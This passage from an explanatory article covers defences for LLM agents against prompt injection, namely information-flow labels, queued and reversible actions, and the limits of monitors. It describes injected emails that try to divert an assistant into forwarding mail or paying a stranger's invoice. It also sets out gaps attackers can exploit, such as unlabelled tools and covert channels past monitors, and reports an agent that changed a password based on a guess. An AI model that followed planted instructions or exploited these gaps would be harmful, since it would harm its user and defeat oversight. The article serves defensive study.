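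Two levels are too coarse for an office, where Daniel and the accountant may read different things. A confidentiality label can instead list the permitted readers. A shorter list is stricter, so the join is the intersection of the lists:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Reader A may read the first document but not the second, so A may not read a text based on both. An integrity label can likewise list everyone who may have written to the data. The join is then the union of the two lists, because anyone who could change either source could influence the result.

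Reader lists can prevent a leak even when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example that also fits Priya's office. Daniel emails Priya a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, emails her a question about them. If the assistant reads both emails and drafts a reply, the reply has the label {Priya, Daniel} ∩ {Priya, Marco} = {Priya}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own. If Daniel had copied Marco on his email, the label would be {Priya, Marco} and the assistant could send the reply.

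### The FIDES loop, line by line

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in May 2025, adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. In simplified pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
 1  def loop(state, store, message):
 2      state, action = planner(state, message)
 3      if action is Query(history, tools):
 4          reply = model(history, tools)
 5          reply.label = join(history.label, tools.label)
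 6          return loop(state, store, reply)
 7      if action is Call(tool, args):
 8          if not policy(action): abort()
 9          label = join(action.label, labels(args), labels(reads(tool)))
10          store, result = run(tool, args, store)
11          set_labels(store, writes(tool), label)
12          result.label = label
13          return loop(state, store, result)
14      if action is Finish(answer): return answer
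```

- **Line 1:** The loop receives the planner's memory, the datastore and the latest message. Every message and every item in the datastore has a label. Priya's request normally counts as trusted and public.
- **Line 2:** The planner chooses to query the model, call a tool or finish.
- **Lines 3–6:** For a query, the model receives the conversation and the list of tools. The program cannot tell which parts of the conversation shaped the reply, so the reply gets the join of the labels on everything the model received.
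- **Lines 7–8:** For a tool call, the loop checks the policy first. If the check fails, the tool does not run. In the experiments, the planner then received an error message and could try something else.
- **Line 9:** The loop computes a label for the outcome. It joins the label on the decision to make the call, the labels on the arguments and the labels on everything the tool may read.
- **Lines 10–13:** The tool runs. Its result gets the new label, and so does everything the tool may have changed. If the assistant saves the stranger's text in a file, a later read of that file returns untrusted data.
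- **Line 14:** The answer goes to the user.

Programmers call this method taint tracking because an untrusted source taints whatever it touches. The basic planner puts every tool result into the conversation, so once the assistant has read the stranger's email, every later reply from the model is untrusted.

### Two policies

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- **Consequential actions:** A call with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
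- **Confidentiality:** Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is a permitted reader of the data.

The confidentiality policy limits what a call can disclose, even when an injection determines which call is made. It also blocks some legitimate requests. If only the sender and recipients of an email may read it, Priya is the only permitted reader of a summary of three emails from three people, so the policy would block her request to send that summary to Daniel.

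In their experiments, Costa and colleagues therefore used a looser rule for most messages. A message could go out if its recipients were permitted readers and it contained no untrusted link, or if the decision to send it was trusted. The second condition is a form of robust declassification, in which a disclosure to a new reader counts as intended if no untrusted data could have prompted it. A payment needed only a trusted decision. Under these rules, Priya's assistant behaves as follows:

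| Call | If the planner has read the emails | If the emails stay hidden from the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to Daniel | Refused: the decision is untrusted, and Daniel is not a permitted reader | Allowed: only Priya's request influenced the decision |
| Forward the emails to the outside address | Refused for the same reasons | The planner never reads the instruction |
| Pay the stranger's invoice | Refused: the decision is untrusted | The planner never reads the instruction |

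The looser payment rule ignores the labels on the arguments, which leaves a gap. If Priya asks the assistant to pay the bill in her latest email, the planner can pass on the account number without reading it. The decision to pay is trusted, so the rule permits the payment even if the latest email is the stranger's. The strict version of the policy would refuse the payment, as would IntentCap and Santos-Grueiro's gate, which check the source of each protected argument.

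### A meeting request, and one bit let back in

When a tool returns a result, the FIDES planner compares the label on each part with the label on the conversation so far. If including a part would make the conversation's label stricter, the planner stores that part as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees all other parts directly. For example, it might see a timestamp from the mail server, but only variable names for the subject and body of each email.

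In the earlier example, the assistant creates a calendar event only if one of Priya's three latest emails requests a meeting. The integrity labels develop like this:

| Step | Result | Label on the planner's conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read three emails | Untrusted text, hidden in a variable | Trusted |
| 2. Ask the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, with yes or no as the only possible answers | An untrusted yes or no, hidden in a variable | Trusted |
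| 3. Reveal the answer | "Yes" | Untrusted, but only one bit |
| 4. Ask the quarantined model for the date, time and guests | Untrusted event details, hidden in a variable | Untrusted, but only one bit |
| 5. Create the event from that variable | Runs only if the policy accepts a decision influenced by one untrusted bit | Untrusted, but only one bit |

If the planner had revealed the emails themselves at step 3, the conversation would contain untrusted text of any length, and the policy would block step 5.

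To distinguish these cases, FIDES adds the type of the data to its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, with a yes or no lowest, then a choice from a short list, then free text. The join works on types as it does on the other labels. A developer can then write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes or no but not untrusted text. This is a form of endorsement, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes as letting less trusted data influence a protected decision. Its counterpart for secrets is declassification, the authorised release of restricted data.

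The stranger still controls that bit, so a developer might endorse it for a calendar entry but not for a payment.

*SPA* checks a complete plan before it runs. It adds a condition's label to every step in the branch or loop that the condition controls, so an untrusted answer restricts all the steps it can trigger. In ELBA, Zhou and colleagues use labels to relax the dual-model pattern. A sub-agent that has read untrusted data can still use the tools that the labels allow.

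### The AgentDojo results from 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which had 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. An injection task is something the attacker wants the agent to do. The team paired every user task with every injection task from the same setting. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the planted instructions mentioned its tools by name.

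After a manual review of the benchmark's scoring, the team counted these successful injections:

| Design | Without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Without policies, FIDES's planner could reveal an untrusted variable and follow the instructions in it. In a defence tested for comparison, the model began by discarding the tools its task did not need, but 20 injections still succeeded.

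The review removed cases in which the benchmark counted a blocked call as a success. It also removed actions that the policies allow, such as creating a calendar event with no guests, and injections that changed only the agent's wording, such as a planted travel recommendation. The zeros therefore mean that no attack broke the policies, though an attacker could still have influenced what the user read.

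The labels were also unusually good. AgentDojo has none of its own, so the team marked every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used as untrusted, which meant no attack could arrive through a field that someone had forgotten to label.

The cost appears in the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

| Setting | Basic planner | Basic planner with policies | FIDES | FIDES with policies |
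|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

The policies hurt the basic planner most because it reads every result, which taints its conversation almost immediately. Travel is an exception because many of its tools may run after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as nothing confidential leaks, so hiding the data only made the work harder.

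Turning on the policies reduced FIDES's task completion less, but the extra complexity of variables had already reduced it considerably. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when needed. With o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, FIDES with policies completed 68.0% of the travel tasks, 56.2% of the banking tasks and 54.3% of the Slack tasks. Many of the remaining banking failures were by design, since those tasks told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

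Hiding data can also lead a model to guess. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The description that would have shown whether the transaction was suspicious was hidden in a variable. The agent saw a large amount, decided the transaction was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

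### Counting interruptions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparing an agent that uses labels with an unprotected one is unfair. In practice, an agent without labels asks a person to approve each consequential call, so its high completion rate assumes unlimited human help. An agent with labels has to ask only when a call fails the policy.

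They therefore count interruptions. Let *v* be the number of calls in a run that need a person's approval. The interruption load is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes. The completion rate at *k* is

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) / (number of tasks).

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes on its own, and TCR@∞ is the usual completion rate. The basic planner's 98.8% in banking is a TCR@∞, while the 52.5% for FIDES is a TCR@0.

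The Prudentia agent uses the same enforcement as FIDES but also shows the model the label on its own conversation and a note on each tool about the policy that applies. Before revealing a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make next.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving calls one by one. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the conversation becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls, but if the user endorses the email, the agent treats it as trusted and needs no further approval. When no consequential call will follow, Prudentia can read the data without asking.

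Kolluri and colleagues decided not to let users declassify data in the same way. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on who receives it, so Prudentia prompts the user about each call.

The table gives the interruption load over a full run of AgentDojo, with TCR@0 in brackets:

| Model | Basic agent | Basic agent with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 (28.0%) | 39.4 (38.4%) | 7.8 (50.3%) | 23.8 (42.5%) |
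| o3-mini | 48.2 (24.3%) | 32.4 (35.5%) | 18.8 (50.1%) | 16.4 (59.1%) |
| o4-mini | 48.6 (32.8%) | 34.6 (42.5%) | 36.8 (53.2%) | 19.2 (59.4%) |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 (35.1%) | 40.4 (43.4%) | 41.3 (57.1%) | 7.3 (72.7%) |

With GPT-5, Prudentia interrupted the user about a sixth as often as FIDES and completed 80.0% of tasks overall, compared with 78.9% for FIDES. With GPT-4o, it did worse than FIDES on both measures in the table, so the approach seems to need a model that can plan around the rules. The load counts only completed tasks, so an agent that fails often can look better than it is. FIDES with GPT-4o had a low load partly because it completed only 56.3% of tasks even with unlimited approvals.

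On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, no attack succeeded against Prudentia, while between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted the basic agent. Prudentia also needed no interruptions. The user tasks were easy for this design because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post and never needed to read untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues simulated all these interruptions, assuming that a person would approve the calls in a successful run and reject any call that an injection caused. Real users may suffer from approval fatigue. An endorsement is also riskier than a single approval, because a user who overlooks one hidden instruction in the to-do email gives it the same authority as the ten legitimate items. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with labels, though the team had not tried to reduce the cost.

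### Who assigns the labels

A policy that relies on labels works only if the labels are correct. Microsoft now offers FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Each tool's developer labels the data the tool returns. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Suppose a developer gives Priya's assistant a tool for reading attachments and forgets the label. The stranger can then put the instructions in an attachment, and the policy will let the assistant pay the invoice. Microsoft is considering a stricter default, which would be safer when a label is missing but would block more work until developers had labelled everything.

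A service can also label its own data. GitHub's tool server can mark files and problem reports from public projects as public and untrusted, and those from private projects as private and trusted. A policy can then block public posts by an agent that has read both an outsider's report and private code. These labels are easy to assign because they depend only on the project's settings. But they are coarse, so if an employee copies a customer's message into a private project, the message is labeled trusted.

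For other services, Microsoft provides a gateway, which has to be part of the trusted computing base. In the gateway, a developer writes a labelling function and a policy for each tool. The developer can avoid some of this work by deriving labels from the descriptions that tools already publish, which include details such as whether a tool reaches the open internet, but a dishonest server can publish a false description.

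Web pages are harder to label, since a shop's page can contain its own text, a stranger's review and the user's card number. In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), website operators are asked to label the parts of each page. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and the browser agent treats everything on other sites as untrusted. Like the other systems, SPIDES hides restricted content behind variables. Clicks need a policy as well, because a click can follow a link or delete an account. SPIDES treats clicks as consequential on trusted sites, where the user may be logged in.

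Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with a correct label on every element and ran 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks with five models. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the input contains untrusted text. SPIDES blocked every attack and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. That system asks the user for approval when data moves from one site to another, so it misses attacks within a single site, such as one that posts private account details in a public comment.

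The result shows what complete labels would make possible, but it is less informative about today's web, where site operators would first have to add them. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats an element as trusted and public if neither it nor any enclosing part of the page has a label. If an operator forgot to label a review section, SPIDES would give reviewers the operator's authority.

Labels can also be too strict. Costa and colleagues use an email's addresses to infer who may read it, so the policy blocks harmless messages when the sender has shared the contents more widely. They suggest that a system could mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. That would reduce blocked calls, but the policy would then depend on a classifier that an attacker may be able to fool.

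### When everything becomes tainted

A join never makes a label less strict, so labels tend to become stricter as work continues, a problem researchers call label creep. In Microsoft's framework, if untrusted text enters the main model's conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text. As a result, an assistant that works for Priya all day would soon be blocked from making payments.

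Dividing the work among several agents helps, since each agent's label covers only what it has received. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much this can help. They generated thousands of tasks as networks of interdependent tool calls, distributed the calls among agents and marked some as sensitive. An agent that received or passed on sensitive data kept the sensitive label from then on. They measured the share of calls that introduced this label or ran under it.

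The layout of the agents moderately affected how much the sensitive label spread. In a star, messages between agents pass through a central agent, which picks up the label and spreads it. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, the share of sensitive calls was about 5 percentage points higher in the star than in a layout where agents exchanged data directly, and about 3 points higher in a ring. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread. Using more agents did too, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

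No layout eliminated the problem, because some calls do depend on sensitive data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels. Their simulation used no language models, and a sensitive call does not always mean blocked work, so the figures measure how far labels spread, not how many tasks failed.

More precise labels are another option. In one method that Costa and colleagues cite, the program looks for the part of the conversation that influenced the model's reply, then generates the reply again from that part alone. The new reply needs only the labels on the text the model received, so it can be less restricted without weakening the guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source, though a wrong estimate could allow a call that a strict label would have blocked.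 The paper also proposes using proof of origin to justify a less restrictive label, for example when a known maintainer has signed a code change. A signature shows who approved the change, but the maintainer may still have copied something harmful into it.

### What the labels take for granted

FIDES assumes that the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model are trustworthy. Like a fixed plan, it therefore offers no protection if Priya pastes the stranger's email into her request.

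The tools must also behave as declared, because FIDES relies at lines 9 and 11 of the loop on declarations of what each tool may read and change. Suppose the assistant's note-taking tool writes to a file that its developer left out of the declaration. The assistant saves a summary of the stranger's email there, and the next day it reads the file back as trusted data. A tool could also send data somewhere its description doesn't mention, and the policy would have no label to check.

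FIDES trusts the model only while the conversation is trusted, and during that time it treats every decision as a faithful reading of the user's request. Once the model has read untrusted text, the policies do not rely on its judgement, and the SPIDES tests gave the attacker full control at that point. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels do not protect against a model that misunderstands the user or invents a detail, so they say labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

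*APPA* (2026) makes fewer assumptions about the model and allows for it to propose arbitrary calls, whether because of an injection or its own error. Developers can also give a tool conditions that do not depend on labels, such as requiring that another call has already taken place or that someone with authority approves.

Priya's assistant needs such conditions as well. If the model misreads her request and addresses the summary to a different Daniel, the looser rule for messages would allow the email because no untrusted text influenced the decision. A gateway that permits mail only to the right address would stop it.

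## Holding effects back and undoing them

The gateway, the fixed plan and the labels all act before a tool call runs. If one of them wrongly lets a call through, the effect is immediate, and the wrong Daniel has Priya's summary within seconds. A developer can also put a delay between the agent's decisions and their effects. The agent works on a copy of the data and puts outgoing messages in a queue, and another component later releases everything or discards it. Some effects cannot wait, so the component needs a way to undo them.

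### Previews, copies and transactions

A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. A logging interpreter does this for a whole program, and some services offer it for single calls. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites the cloud platform AWS and the container manager Kubernetes as examples, and suggests that more services should show users the state an agent's action would produce, so that users can approve it first. The preview can go out of date, though. If Priya previews a clean-up of her receipts folder at noon and runs it at one o'clock, the clean-up may delete a receipt that arrived in between.

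A system can save a snapshot of the current state and then let an action run for real. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, describes a program that copies the agent's project folder before each command that might change it, and restores the copy if the command ends with an error. It recovered from all 20 failures in the test. With a 250-megabyte folder, an installation command took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these times imply about 39%. The program also discards the snapshot as soon as a command succeeds, so it cannot undo a command that succeeds but deletes the wrong files.

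Copying a whole folder is wasteful if the command changes only one file. With copy-on-write, the agent gets its own view of the existing files, and the system copies a file only when the agent first changes it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) reports creating such a branch in under 350 microseconds and merging small changes back in under a millisecond. An agent can try several solutions in parallel branches. When the first branch commits its changes, making them final, the system invalidates the others. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) gives each branch a similar view, an approach that also suits large binary files that the version-control program Git handles poorly.

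An agent's state includes its files, its conversation and its running processes. If a program restores the files but not the conversation, the model may refer to work that no longer exists. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a system called DeltaBox restores running processes as well as files, and AgentRewind restores the agent's context together with its environment.

Databases have long offered transactions, in which a program makes several changes and then either commits them all or rolls them all back. If Priya's assistant moves 50 pounds from one budget to another, the database keeps both halves of the transfer or neither. GoEX, Patil and colleagues' system, can hold a transaction open until the user has seen the result. Other users may have to wait until the transaction closes.

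### Queues and sagas

A database can roll back its own records but not an email. Messages and payments therefore go into a queue, often called an outbox. This version of the earlier `run` function combines an outbox with a copy of the files:

```
def run_task(program):
    files, outbox, results = copy(real_files), [], []
    action = program(results)
    while action != Done():
        if is_outgoing(action):              # messages and payments
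            outbox.append(action)
            results.append("queued")
        else:
            results.append(perform(action, files))
        action = program(results)
    if check(changes(files), outbox):
        publish(files)
        for item in outbox: release(item)
```

If the check fails, the program drops the copy and the queue, and nothing outside has changed. The check also covers the whole task, so it can catch a harmful combination of calls that each looked harmless.

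Some effects cannot stay in a queue that long. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long database transactions that hold data that shorter ones need. A saga splits the long transaction into short ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which commits immediately. Every step that may need undoing has a compensating step *C*. If the saga fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from *C*ⱼ back to *C*₁.

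Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a hotel, a rental car and a flight, then emails a confirmation. Suppose it books the flight last:

1. The agent reserves the hotel and receives a real confirmation.
2. It reserves the car.
3. The flight reservation fails.
4. The system cancels the car, then the hotel, and pays the hotel's cancellation fee.

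Compensation is weaker than a database rollback because the fee remains, and the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime. The compensating steps also need information about what happened, so *SagaLLM* (2025), which applies sagas to groups of agents, stores the inputs and outputs of each step. It can then compensate even when the agent that took the step is no longer available.

### The output-commit problem

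Restoring a system's earlier state does not recall output it has already sent. Before sending output, a system must therefore make sure that it will never have to roll back to a state from before the output was sent. This is called the output-commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines the outside world as the input and output devices that cannot roll back. For Priya's assistant, that world includes the bank and Daniel.

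Suppose the assistant pays Marlow Paper, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint, a state saved before the payment. The bank has a record of the payment but the assistant does not, so it pays again. Ordinary software would repeat the identical request, which the bank might recognise as a duplicate. A language model may write a slightly different request, which the bank would treat as new. *ACRFence* (2026) tested this failure and found a duplicate action in all 10 trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that did not. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a checkpoint can also revive a permission that an agent has already used up. Of the 435 works it surveys, only 27 offer any form of rollback.

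The record of outgoing effects therefore has to survive the rollback. A program can also give each request an idempotency key, an identifier it reuses when it retries the request, so that the service performs the action only once.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when a service carries out an action but its confirmation never arrives. Agents using two small open models completed 83.5% of the runs in which no fault occurred. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that just tried again duplicated the effect in 53.3% of trials. Two newer commercial models did no better, recovering in 21.5% of cases with simple retries.

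Idempotency keys raised the commercial models' recovery rate only to 33.2%, because most of the simulated services ignored them. When every service honoured the keys, the rate was 97.2%. The keys don't solve the problem of a fault that interrupts a change with several parts. In those cases, three of the four recovery methods never succeeded, and the fourth, which checked the service's state before trying again, succeeded 25.9% of the time.

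### Four classes of action

Whether an effect has to wait depends largely on whether anything can reverse it. Four classes, close to those in *Revisable by Design* (2026), cover the possibilities:

- **No effect:** the action changes nothing outside the program.
- **Reversible:** another action restores the earlier state exactly.
- **Compensable:** no action restores the earlier state, but one leads to an acceptable state at an acceptable cost.
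- **Irreversible:** no such action exists, or it costs too much.

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to summarise her emails for Daniel, enter Marlow's invoice in her accounts and pay it:

| Action | Class | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read three emails | No effect, or reversible if the server marks them as read | At once |
| Write the summary | No effect | At once |
| Enter the invoice in the accounts | Reversible until someone relies on the new figures | At once in the copy; in the real accounts after the check |
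| Pay Marlow £45 | Compensable if Marlow would refund a mistake | After the check |
| Send the summary to Daniel | Irreversible | After the check |
| Pay the stranger's invoice, if the model follows the injected text | Irreversible in practice | Never, if the check works |

The queue must hold every action until the assistant has proposed the last one and the check has run. That way, the check can compare both payments with Priya's request before either is sent.

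*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have saved the complete earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The paper's scheme has five classes because it distinguishes actions whose recovery requires a person or outside process from actions that nobody can recover. In its draft list of 536 agent tools, 333 have no effect, and only 49 of the other 203 are reversible or compensable.

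The state needed to undo an action has to be saved before the action runs, because a command that deletes a database leaves nothing to reconstruct it from. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool therefore has a preparation step that saves what is needed to reverse its action. External mail and payments can't be reversed, so the system holds calls to those tools until all agents earlier in its order have committed.

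The name of a tool is often not enough to classify it. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, and reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. People also classify tools differently. Sufi, working with AI suggestions, rated 148 tools from the list, agreed with the list's draft class for only 75, and usually chose a stricter class for the rest.

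### Reads that nobody can take back

Fetching a web page discloses information to the server's owner that can't be taken back. The address can contain text from Priya's emails, and even a harmless address shows the owner which page the assistant requested and when.

A queue doesn't help either, because the agent needs the page before it can continue. In the pseudocode above, `fetch_page` would go straight to `perform`. The program therefore has to check the address before each request, not at the end of the task.

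Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule on recorded agent runs. Once a session has read any data, the rule treats every call that could carry data out as irreversible, unless its destination is on an approved list. In 29 attacked runs where they could identify the harmful action, the rule would have paused all 29. A simpler rule that paused only writes would have caught 18, and the 11 it missed all involved web requests. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule needed only nine more approvals than the simpler one (1,904 compared with 1,895). Both rules averaged about 1.6 approvals per run, and nobody tested how users would respond to them.

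### Undo and transactions for agents

GoEX was an early attempt to build a system that applies these ideas to actions generated by a model. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Waiting to judge the result is safe only if the user can undo a bad one or has limited the possible damage in advance.

GoEX offers two kinds of undo. For a database or folder, it can use transactions or Git, which guarantee reversal within their scope. For other services, a model writes the reverse of each action, such as deleting a message it has just posted. GoEX records which reversals worked, but the first attempt may fail. For databases and files, it can test the model's reversal on a small imitation or a copy. Where no undo exists, GoEX limits the agent's access by giving it the login for a service only if the user's request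 mentions that service. An agent handling Priya's request about email would not get her bank login. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often recovery works.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that works much like `run_task`. It also tracks which data each pending effect came from, much as labels do, so it can stop a message based on a secret file even if the secret no longer appears word for word.

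Cordon's team tested it on 45 tasks with a harmful effect, such as changing a sensitive file through an innocent-looking command. Without protection, the effect went through every time. Imitations of existing defences stopped it in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The team designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so other attacks may be harder to stop. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, Cordon did not reduce the success rate.

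Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, largely because Git does not restore untracked files, and the agent could not continue in any trial. Cordon's main drawback was that it slowed normal operation. When the test approved every pending effect, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, or 22.7% longer.

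Atomix performs reversible actions immediately, keeping a compensating step ready to undo them, and holds irreversible actions until the transaction commits. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in simulated retail tasks, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or other traces. Replaying from a checkpoint did almost as well, with 16 (53%), but most alternatives completed at most 7%.

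The difference was clearer for messages that should not have been sent because their task had failed or become invalid. Of 500 such messages, Atomix sent none, checkpoint replay sent 200 and sagas sent 400. Two other methods also sent none but needed more code for each tool. With the email tool deliberately misclassified, Atomix sent 300, so the class labels are part of its trusted computing base.

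Even a correct queue cannot always release all of its effects or none of them. If it contains a payment and an email, the program has to release one first. If the bank accepts the payment and the mail server then fails permanently, the program cannot take the payment back. Atomix retries, then stops and reports which effects went out. Guaranteeing all or nothing would require both services to support a shared commit procedure, which ordinary mail servers do not.

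### Changes by other people

While the assistant works on its copy of the accounts, Daniel may edit the real ones. The assistant then bases its decisions on old figures, and publishing its copy could overwrite his work. Atomix records what each transaction has read and aborts the transaction if an earlier one has since changed that data. It detects only changes made through Atomix, so it would miss an edit that Daniel makes directly.

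Undoing an agent's action can also erase someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit, and then tried to remove the agent's change. Restoring a snapshot from before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the program left the file for a person to resolve. In a similar test with Git, undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

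### Plans that need a real result

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to pay Marlow and email the bank's reference number to Daniel. The queue holds the payment and returns "queued", so the assistant has no number to put in the email and might invent one. Atomix has the same limitation, since it gives the agent a placeholder for every message or transfer it holds back.

The developer can split the task into two transactions. The program checks and releases the payment in the first, and the assistant then writes the email with the real number in the second. But the payment is already final when the second check happens. A task that alternates between irreversible actions and decisions needs a check at each step, so it ends up working like the gateway that approves one call at a time.

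### Reviewing a list of pending changes

A single review at the end interrupts the user less often, but it may present dozens of file changes and several messages at once. Approval fatigue can then lead Priya to accept the whole list, including the stranger's payment in the middle.

A program can shorten the list by applying fixed rules first. Cordon rejected one clean-up command because it would have deleted more files than the policy allowed, even though every file was in a permitted folder. Cordon also ties each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time, so approving the summary for Daniel does not approve the payment. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen that marks the steps nobody can undo, so users do not assume a button will reverse everything.

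There is little evidence on how well people review such lists. Chen and colleagues measured Cordon's speed with fixed policies that approved every request, rejected risky ones or mixed the two, so their results do not show whether a person would have noticed the harmful item.

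## What can be proved, and the channels that remain

Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from tests, which cover only the attacks someone thought to include. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it needs an exact definition of what the system must prevent. A component that can only watch a program and stop it cannot enforce every such definition.

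### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. A gateway that refuses a call but lets the agent continue is essentially the same kind of mechanism.

Such a mechanism has only the steps so far to go on. It cannot see what the program will do later, or what it would have done with other data. A rule that it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

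- The rule judges each run on its own.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right, because the program might stop at any moment.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It permits every step before the first read, and every step except sending afterwards.

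Access control is also a safety property, but a promise that every request will eventually get an answer is not, because an answer could always arrive later. A deadline turns the promise into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. If Priya's rule is that Marlow Paper must receive its money by Thursday, the gateway can detect that Thursday has passed but can't prevent it from passing.

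Secrecy fails the condition that a rule must judge each run on its own, because whether a reply reveals a secret depends on what the assistant would have written if the secret were different. Suppose the stranger writes to Priya, who is secretly looking for a new job, and the assistant replies "Thanks for your message". The stranger learns nothing if the assistant would have sent the same words whatever her plans, but the reply gives her away if it would have written "Thank you for your message" had she been staying. The record of the actual run is the same in both cases, so checking that record alone can't show whether the reply revealed her secret.

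Blocking messages can even create a leak. Suppose the assistant sends the stranger a "yes" or a "no" at random, which reveals nothing. If a filter blocks every "no" while Priya is job-hunting, a stranger who receives a "no" learns that she is not job-hunting.

A monitor can still protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as the rule about file reads. It then blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones.

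### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. He called the task of ensuring that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner the confinement problem. He noted that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a bad calculation, which produces wrong results.

He sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

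- **Storage:** The program writes the data to a file that its owner can read, or remembers it until the owner next runs the program.
- **Legitimate channels:** The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. A standard form of bill can reduce this to a few bits, but removing the last bits takes far more drastic measures.
- **Covert channels:** These pass information through something not meant to carry it. For example, the program alternates between heavy and light use of the computer, and another program measures how much it slows down. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code can get a message through however small the effect is.

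File locks can serve as storage for leaking data, even when the confined program only reads files. On a system that does not let one program read a file while another writes to it, the confined program can send a bit by opening a file for reading or leaving it closed. Its owner's program tries to write to the file and learns the bit from whether the attempt succeeds. Lampson showed how two programs could exchange a stream of bits this way using three files.

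A program that can call no other program cannot leak, but it is rarely useful. Lampson therefore proposed "masking", in which the customer decides in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The operating system then enforces that decision, for example by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. A fixed plan does something similar for Priya's assistant, because her request determines which messages the program will send before it has read anything confidential. The plan usually doesn't fix when they are sent. Where masking would take too many resources, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

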